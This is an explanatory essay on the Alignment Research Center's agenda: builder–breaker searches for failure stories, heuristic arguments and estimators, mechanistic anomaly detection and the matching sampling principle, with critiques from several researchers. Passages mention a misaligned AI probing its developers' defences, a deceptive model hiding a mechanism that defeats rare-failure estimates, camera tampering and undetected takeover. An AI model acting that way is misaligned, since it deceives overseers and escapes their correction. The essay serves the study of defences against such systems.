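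People believed the hypothesis largely because attempts to find faster algorithms had failed. Beame (2024), in *CSE 599I Course Notes*, called conjectures of this kind reasonable because more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force. Vassilevska Williams and Williams (2024), in *Some Improved SAT Algorithms*, told their students that they needed to know the existing techniques for solving the problem faster to understand why people believed the hypothesis.

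In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted it. Xu Yue (2026), in *China Science Daily*, reported that the computer scientist Ryan Williams led the outside effort to understand and check the result, and recruited Impagliazzo and Paturi to help. An internal Claude model at Anthropic also found a refutation. Anthropic (2026), in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*, gives an algorithm whose running-time exponent, as a fraction of n, approaches zero as n grows. Anthropic formalised the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

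A new kind of searcher therefore found something that many capable people had missed over decades of work. This fits the calculation above, in which repeated searches add little when the searchers have the same blind spots. We can't estimate from one refuted hypothesis how often such beliefs are wrong, but it does show that a precise question and a long search don't guarantee the right answer.

However, the case is a milder warning than it first appears. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's best version of the algorithm is still an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could hold an input that large, so a breaker whose story relied on such a computer would lose the round.

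Szeider also checked that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, for a slightly weaker bound. Alignment has no equivalent check, because no proof checker can determine whether a failure story is plausible. AI systems could help look for these stories and might find some that people miss.

### Whether a failure exists and how likely it is

A search for counterexamples looks for any plausible failure, but a developer also needs to know how likely failure is. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* (2021), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described a situation in which assuming the worst is a good prediction. A misaligned AI may search for weaknesses in its developers' defences, and blocking some of its strategies achieves little if others remain.

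Gradient descent, however, is not an adversary. If a few misaligned models could get through training, the risk depends on how common they are among the models that training might produce. Shlegeris noted that if half of those models were aligned, developers would have a 50% chance of getting an aligned one. He wrote that he had confused this situation with an adversarial one until a few days before the post.

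A method with one known but very rare failure could be safer than a method that nobody has broken because few people have examined it. A researcher playing the builder–breaker game would reject the first and keep the second. Shlegeris also gave a reason for working this way that fits ARC's aims. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, even though this is usually false, because a scheme that works under that assumption also works in easier conditions. This justifies looking for methods that work in the worst case, but failure to find a counterexample is still not an estimate of a method's risk.

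### Failures that nobody can describe

Nate Soares of MIRI argued in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022) that the ELK plan doesn't engage with the central problem. He expects a "sharp left turn", a point at which an AI's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. The new abilities might not come from gradient descent, much as human technology accumulated through culture, not genes. A reporter trained alongside the AI might then stop understanding its concepts. A reporter that still understood them would need to be very capable itself, and developers would have to keep it honest through the same transition. Soares thought the plan was mostly "assuming its way out" of this problem.

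Christiano replied that ARC already looks for failures of this kind. Its researchers write down specific ways in which an AI's abilities could extend beyond training, such as longer chains of valid deduction or continued trial and error after deployment. They then ask whether a proposed alignment method would extend with them, and add any gap to their list of problems. He discussed several sources of new ability, including a search process that runs inside the model, and saw real difficulties but none that looked fatal. He found Soares's account too vague to test and asked for a concrete example.

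Another commenter objected that working only on concrete failures would produce strategies that ignore unknown unknowns. Christiano compared this to telling a cryptographer not to bother with a known way of intercepting messages, because the real difficulty is that security is hard. He thought people who are good at security spend most of their time on concrete risks. He conceded that his methodology would have a problem if there were a good argument that plans will fail even though nobody could give a concrete story of how, but he had not seen such an argument.

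This is a good defence of how ARC chooses its next problem. It gives less reason to trust a method that nobody has broken, because any remaining flaws are ones the searchers could not turn into a story. If Soares is right that the worst flaws are hard to describe in this way, even a very thorough search might have little chance of finding them.

### What a positive argument would add

Several researchers would ask the builder for more than a proposal with no known counterexample. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski has the builder argue that a plan is safe. The argument should proceed by sound steps from a few explicit, highly plausible assumptions to a meaningful guarantee. The breaker attacks the assumptions or finds a case in which they hold and the outcome is still bad.

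This version of the game can handle probabilities. Suppose the builder assumes that at least one coin in a series will land heads, and the breaker answers that they could all land tails. The builder can reasonably dismiss that possibility if there are billions of coins, but it may be too likely to accept if there are only ten. Demski adds that one improbable counterexample may still matter if it suggests many similar ones whose combined probability is too high.

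He also suggests counting how many assumptions could be false before the case for safety fails. For example, there might be three arguments for safety, each relying on a different pair of three assumptions. If any one assumption is false, one argument still holds, so the safety margin is one. A single argument that needs all its assumptions has a margin of zero.

Alex Turner, commenting as TurnTrout, objected that the game leads researchers to treat speculative dangers as settled and to retreat into a "tiny and contorted part" of the possible solutions. If a breaker suggests that a model might learn to pursue its reward signal, Turner would rather test which training conditions produce that result. Demski replied that the builder can run such a test, though he doubted that observations of current systems would carry over to much more capable ones. Turner accepted that his complaint was about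 how people usually play the game. The complaint still matters when interpreting a proposal's survival, since a strange and complicated proposal might survive partly because it is hard to analyse.

In 2021, Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, asked for a "training story", an account of what kind of model training should produce and why it would produce that model instead of another. Companies and regulators need a similar account when they decide whether to train or deploy a system. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers present a structured argument that their AI systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A developer might argue, for example, that its system is completely unable to cause one.

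These demands resemble Christiano's own last step, which is to argue that no failure story can exist. Without that argument, a search that finds no counterexample could still support one premise of a safety case, but developers would need some evidence of how often such searches catch real flaws. Developers could get some of that evidence by experimentally testing other claims that rest on arguments with a similar structure, which is one of the checks Christiano described to Wei Dai. If many of those claims turn out to be false, a claim that has merely survived criticism deserves much less trust.

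## Can heuristic arguments supply a positive reason to believe a model is safe?

A proof would be the most convincing argument that a model won't fail, but ARC doubts that anyone can prove much about large neural networks. Since 2022 it has looked for a weaker kind of deductive argument, one that shows failure is improbable. A computer could check such an argument, though later arguments might overturn it. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) sets out the idea, starting from mathematics, where people often deduce a good estimate of a quantity long before anyone can prove it correct.

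### Counting twin primes

Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose you want to know how many there are below a large number N. A random number x below N is prime with probability of about 1/ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm, and the same goes for x + 2. Calculating how often both are prime is extremely hard, so you treat the two events as independent and multiply:

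P(x and x + 2 are both prime) ≈ 1/ln N × 1/ln N = 1/ln² N

That gives about N/ln² N twin primes below N. Christiano and colleagues call this default the presumption of independence. If you know nothing about how two events relate, you multiply their estimated probabilities and revise the result if you find a connection.

For twin primes, whether x is prime is correlated with whether x + 2 is prime. Any prime x above 2 is odd, so x + 2 is also odd, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. Any prime x other than 3 is not a multiple of 3, which raises the chance that x + 2 is a multiple of 3 from 1/3 to 1/2 and so cuts its chance of being prime by a quarter. After similar corrections for 5, 7 and all the other primes, the estimate is about 30% higher than N/ln² N.

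The same reasoning gives the wrong answer for pairs of primes x and x + 1. One of any two neighbouring numbers is even, so 2 and 3 are the only such pair. Yet the first step again gives N/ln² N pairs, and applying the presumption a second time gives a probability of 1 that there are infinitely many.

### What the estimate leaves out

The estimate for twin primes could be wrong by chance or because everybody has overlooked some connection. You should expect about one pair between 10,000 and 10,100, but chance could easily make it none or two. Christiano and colleagues stress that the probabilities in a heuristic argument measure only chance, which is why the argument about x and x + 1 could reach a probability of 1 and still be wrong.

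Another of their examples is a³ + b³ = c³. If cubes were scattered roughly at random, this equation would almost certainly have solutions in positive whole numbers, including about three among numbers up to a million. There are none in that range. If the estimate were right, the chance of finding none would be about 5%, which is suspicious but not decisive. The explanation is that any large solution would have to come from a smaller one through a fixed formula, so if there are no small solutions, there are none at all. Once you know this, the probability of a solution falls from 1 to 0.

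A heuristic argument about a model would have the same weakness, because it would depend on nobody having overlooked a connection, and its stated failure rate would not include that risk. It would still be a positive reason to believe the model is safe, because it would derive a low failure rate from the model's weights, whereas a failed search for counterexamples only shows that nobody has found one. It would also improve on such a search by giving critics a list of independence assumptions to attack.

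### A program that weighs the arguments

A proof checker is a program that takes a statement and a supposed proof, and returns "true", "false" or "don't know". One valid proof is enough to decide whether the statement is true. Christiano and colleagues wanted a similar program, which they call a heuristic estimator, for heuristic arguments. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and always returns a best estimate of the quantity, even if the set is empty. It needs a set because there may be a good argument for expecting a high value and another for expecting a low one.

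They want an estimator to have six properties:

- The estimate of a known constant is that constant.
- The estimate of a sum is the sum of the estimates.
- If someone proves that a quantity is at least zero, the estimate stays at or above zero once the estimator has the proof.
- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering the arguments changes nothing.
- If there is no reason to think that X and Y are related, the estimate of X × Y is the product of their estimates.

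In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six. The simplest candidate assumes independence everywhere, and a small circuit shows how it fails. Three inputs, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, pass through several gates. The last gate outputs 1 when exactly one of two earlier AND gates outputs 1. Working through the circuit gate by gate gives each AND gate a 3/8 chance of outputting 1, so the estimate for the whole circuit is

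(3/8 × 5/8) + (5/8 × 3/8) = 30/64

or almost half. But the two AND gates share an input, so they agree on six of the eight possible input settings. The true answer is 2/8.

A better estimator keeps track of how quantities vary together. The best candidate, cumulant propagation, tracks averages, covariances (which measure how far two quantities rise and fall together) and similar statistics for larger groups. It can't track all of these, so it sets the rest to zero, which can produce impossible estimates. Suppose X, Y and Z each have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. X and Y have a covariance of 0.9, as do Y and Z, but the estimator doesn't track the covariance of X and Z and treats it as zero. Its estimate for the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² is then 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2, although a square can't be negative. Cumulant propagation has the other five properties but lacks the one about proofs.

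### Arguments chosen to mislead

Unlike a new proof, a new heuristic argument can take you further from the truth, even if it is valid. Say you want to estimate A + B + C, where each is either +1 or −1 and you don't know which. Your estimate is 0. Then someone proves that A is +1, and you raise your estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true answer is −1, so your error has grown from 1 to 2.

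Someone who picks which arguments you see can exploit this, and letting an opponent pick arguments for the other side doesn't always help. Christiano and colleagues describe a long sum in which a third of the values are +2 and the rest are −1. The values average zero, but the debater who wants a high total can reveal a +2 on every turn, while the opponent can only reveal a −1. The estimate keeps rising although the true total is finite.

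They thought that such failures happen only with badly behaved quantities, and wrote that if this were wrong, the problem "would call into question the entire project". The problem would be especially serious if developers relied on an untrusted AI for arguments about its own safety.

### Sampling and deduction

Researchers usually learn how a network behaves by running it on many inputs. If a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs, it almost certainly outputs 1 most of the time. Christiano and colleagues accept that this evidence is more convincing than a heuristic argument for the same conclusion, because there is no key consideration to overlook. But the test doesn't show why the circuit behaves that way. They call this kind of reasoning inductive, because it assumes that untested inputs resemble the tested ones. A deductive estimate works from the structure of the circuit.

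ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls an estimate of the second kind "mechanistic" and illustrates how strict the idea is. Suppose a mechanistic estimator starts from a default estimate of 0, then runs a network on 100 of its 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Sampling would put the average output at 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2ⁿ, because without an argument about the network's structure, the estimator can't infer anything about the other outputs from those 100.

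Christiano and colleagues connected heuristic arguments to safety in an appendix. Testing a model on examples is a poor way to measure very rare failures, predict behaviour in new situations, or notice that a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Interpretability research could help, but it usually requires people to understand what a network is doing, and formal verification requires certainty. A heuristic argument requires neither human understanding nor certainty. It could be as large as the network and just as hard for people to understand, as long as a program can use it.

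ARC wanted to use heuristic arguments to estimate the probability of a rare catastrophe and to elicit latent knowledge (ELK). For ELK, it developed an approach called mechanistic anomaly detection. If developers had an explanation of why a model's predictions usually come true, they could flag a case in which the same prediction came true for a different reason, such as camera tampering.

Work on the second use, anomaly detection, has stalled. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a personal account by one of ARC's researchers, reports that nobody has turned anomaly detection into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC now concentrates on explaining why models perform well and on estimating rare failures.

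### Matching random sampling

The same account gives ARC's plan for aligning a powerful AI:

1. Watch the model's training and record each piece of structure that gradient descent adds to the weights.
2. Use these records as an explanation that improves a mechanistic estimate of the model's behaviour.
3. Estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe on the inputs it is likely to meet.
4. Train the model to bring that estimate down.

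Step 3 needs a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI models that investigates each output at length. An estimate that relies on the detector will share its mistakes. In comments on his 2026 post about the agenda, Christiano said that the estimated chance of an investigation finding something horribly wrong should jump when a model starts trying to take over. He acknowledged that this does not hold for a takeover that investigators would never notice, which is the problem ELK was meant to solve.

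Step 2 assumes that there is always some structure to record. Under this assumption, which ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, there is a reason whenever a computation does something that a heuristic argument would not predict. The history of mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than 1, and many decades later mathematicians found a heuristic explanation. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC until January 2025, named the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns square grids of 1s and −1s, as a difficult case for the principle. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected the conjecture to be true, but he and his colleagues could find no simple argument for it.

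*Competing with sampling* turned the general hope into a specific target, the matching sampling principle. Running a network on k random inputs estimates its average output with an expected squared error of

variance of the output / k

The principle is a conjecture that, for any type of network, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well in roughly the same computing time. The estimator also receives an explanation of the network that is at most about as long as the network's list of weights. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer to a question, the estimator has to do well on average over many randomly chosen questions about the network.

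An estimator that only matched sampling would not be good enough to find very rare failures, but ARC expects an estimator that always at least matches sampling to do far better on networks with a lot of structure. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. The catastrophe rate is one in 10¹⁸, so you would need about 10¹⁸ samples to measure it directly. If you know about the three conditions, you can measure the rate of each separately, with about three million samples in total, and multiply the rates.

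A breaker can attack this example too, by proposing a hidden mechanism that makes all three conditions hold together on one input in a trillion. The true rate would then be a million times higher than the estimate, and three million samples would almost certainly include no such input. A deceptive model might contain such a mechanism. *A Mike's-Eye View* accordingly describes the aim as breaking a model into pieces "that can't conspire against you". The no-coincidence principle implies that the link would have a structural reason, but the estimate improves only if the explanation includes that reason.

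### Results so far

ARC first tried to estimate how often small language models produce some rare output. *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* compares two approaches. Importance sampling picks inputs that make the output more common, then corrects for that choice. Activation extrapolation uses the values inside the network. According to *Low probability estimation*, a page by the research organisation FAR.AI about work led by ARC's Jacob Hilton, the best importance-sampling methods were more accurate than activation extrapolation on models with one to four layers, but activation extrapolation was still more accurate than plain sampling.

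The team then moved to untrained networks with random weights, where it had more success. It developed a form of cumulant propagation that estimates the average output of very wide random networks better than sampling does. But the method breaks down as the number of layers grows, as ARC acknowledges in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (2026). Trained networks are much harder. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights where only the second is trained, but it had not solved even that case.

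In the challenge, which ARC runs with the contest platform AIcrowd, outsiders try to improve on ARC's methods for random networks, with prizes of at least $100,000. Contestants receive a network's weights and must estimate its average outputs with limited computation. They may use any method, including sampling, but ARC strongly expects the best methods to be mechanistic.

ARC's website listed no contest results in November 2026. *A Provably Near-Optimal Spherical-Cubature Estimator* (skibidi toilet, 2026) describes an entry for 32-layer networks that uses cubature, which averages a function by evaluating it at carefully chosen points. A win for such a method would be awkward for ARC, because the method still infers the average from a limited number of points.

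### How a breaker attacks the plan

The most general attack uses cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from its code except its output for each input. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, analysing the finished model would be hopeless. ARC's repair is to watch the model during training and find each structure before it can be hidden.

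*Competing with sampling* accepts that, with this repair, finding the explanation might take as much computation as training the model, doubling the total. Matolcsi pointed out that a company might also build new systems on an old model that ARC never watched, and might then have to train a new model from scratch.

Matolcsi worried most about facts that have no explanation inside a network. A language model continues "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, so an explanation of the model has to take this pattern as given. The same reasoning could let an explanation take as given that the model behaves nicely whenever people ask it to. Such an explanation would be useless for safety, and he could not see how to decide which patterns an explanation may take as given.

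Matolcsi also thought the search for explanations could run out of time before it reached anything important. A model may have learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without having learned that gravity explains both. A search that rewards good explanations might use up its time rediscovering Newton's theory and never explain why the model behaves nicely. He gave the ambitious version of the agenda about a 0% chance of success and said his former colleagues usually gave it 10–20%.

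Christiano replied in 2026 that the plan had changed. In a purely computational setting, such as a chess program playing a known opponent, ARC now wants to explain everything, including how much losing a queen lowers the program's chance of winning. It takes facts as given only when they come from real-world data, and it looks for the simplest facts that suffice, such as "Obama" following "Barack". The claim "This model always behaves nicely when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the search should favour simpler facts from which the behaviour follows.

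He also thought ARC no longer needed to decide which behaviour to explain first. A single explanation, about as large as the model, would cover all the structure the model had learned, and the estimator would handle the remaining detail by computing for longer. *A Mike's-Eye View* adds a reason to trust facts learned from data, which is that nothing has shaped the world to fool people, whereas training may have shaped the model to do so.

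This is a clearer answer than Matolcsi had in 2025, but Christiano admitted that the changes make the agenda look much more ambitious and move the difficulty to its earlier steps. ARC still has to choose which facts about the world to model, and it has not yet tested whether it can separate those facts from a real model's own reasoning.

### ARC's own odds

Nobody has yet produced a heuristic argument that a trained AI system is safe. ARC's test cases include AlgZoo, a collection of networks trained on simple tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list. These networks are tiny compared with AI companies' models, which have billions or trillions of weights. Christiano said in 2026 that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

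In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, so that a process like gradient descent could do both. He gives the second bet less than even odds, though he is encouraged by mathematicians' record of explaining the patterns they discover.

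He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. He thinks the work is worth pursuing because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he knows of no better backup. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might lower the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%.

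Christiano also thinks that if the agenda fails, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6–12 months. *A Mike's-Eye View* says that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into an explanation that an estimator can use, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
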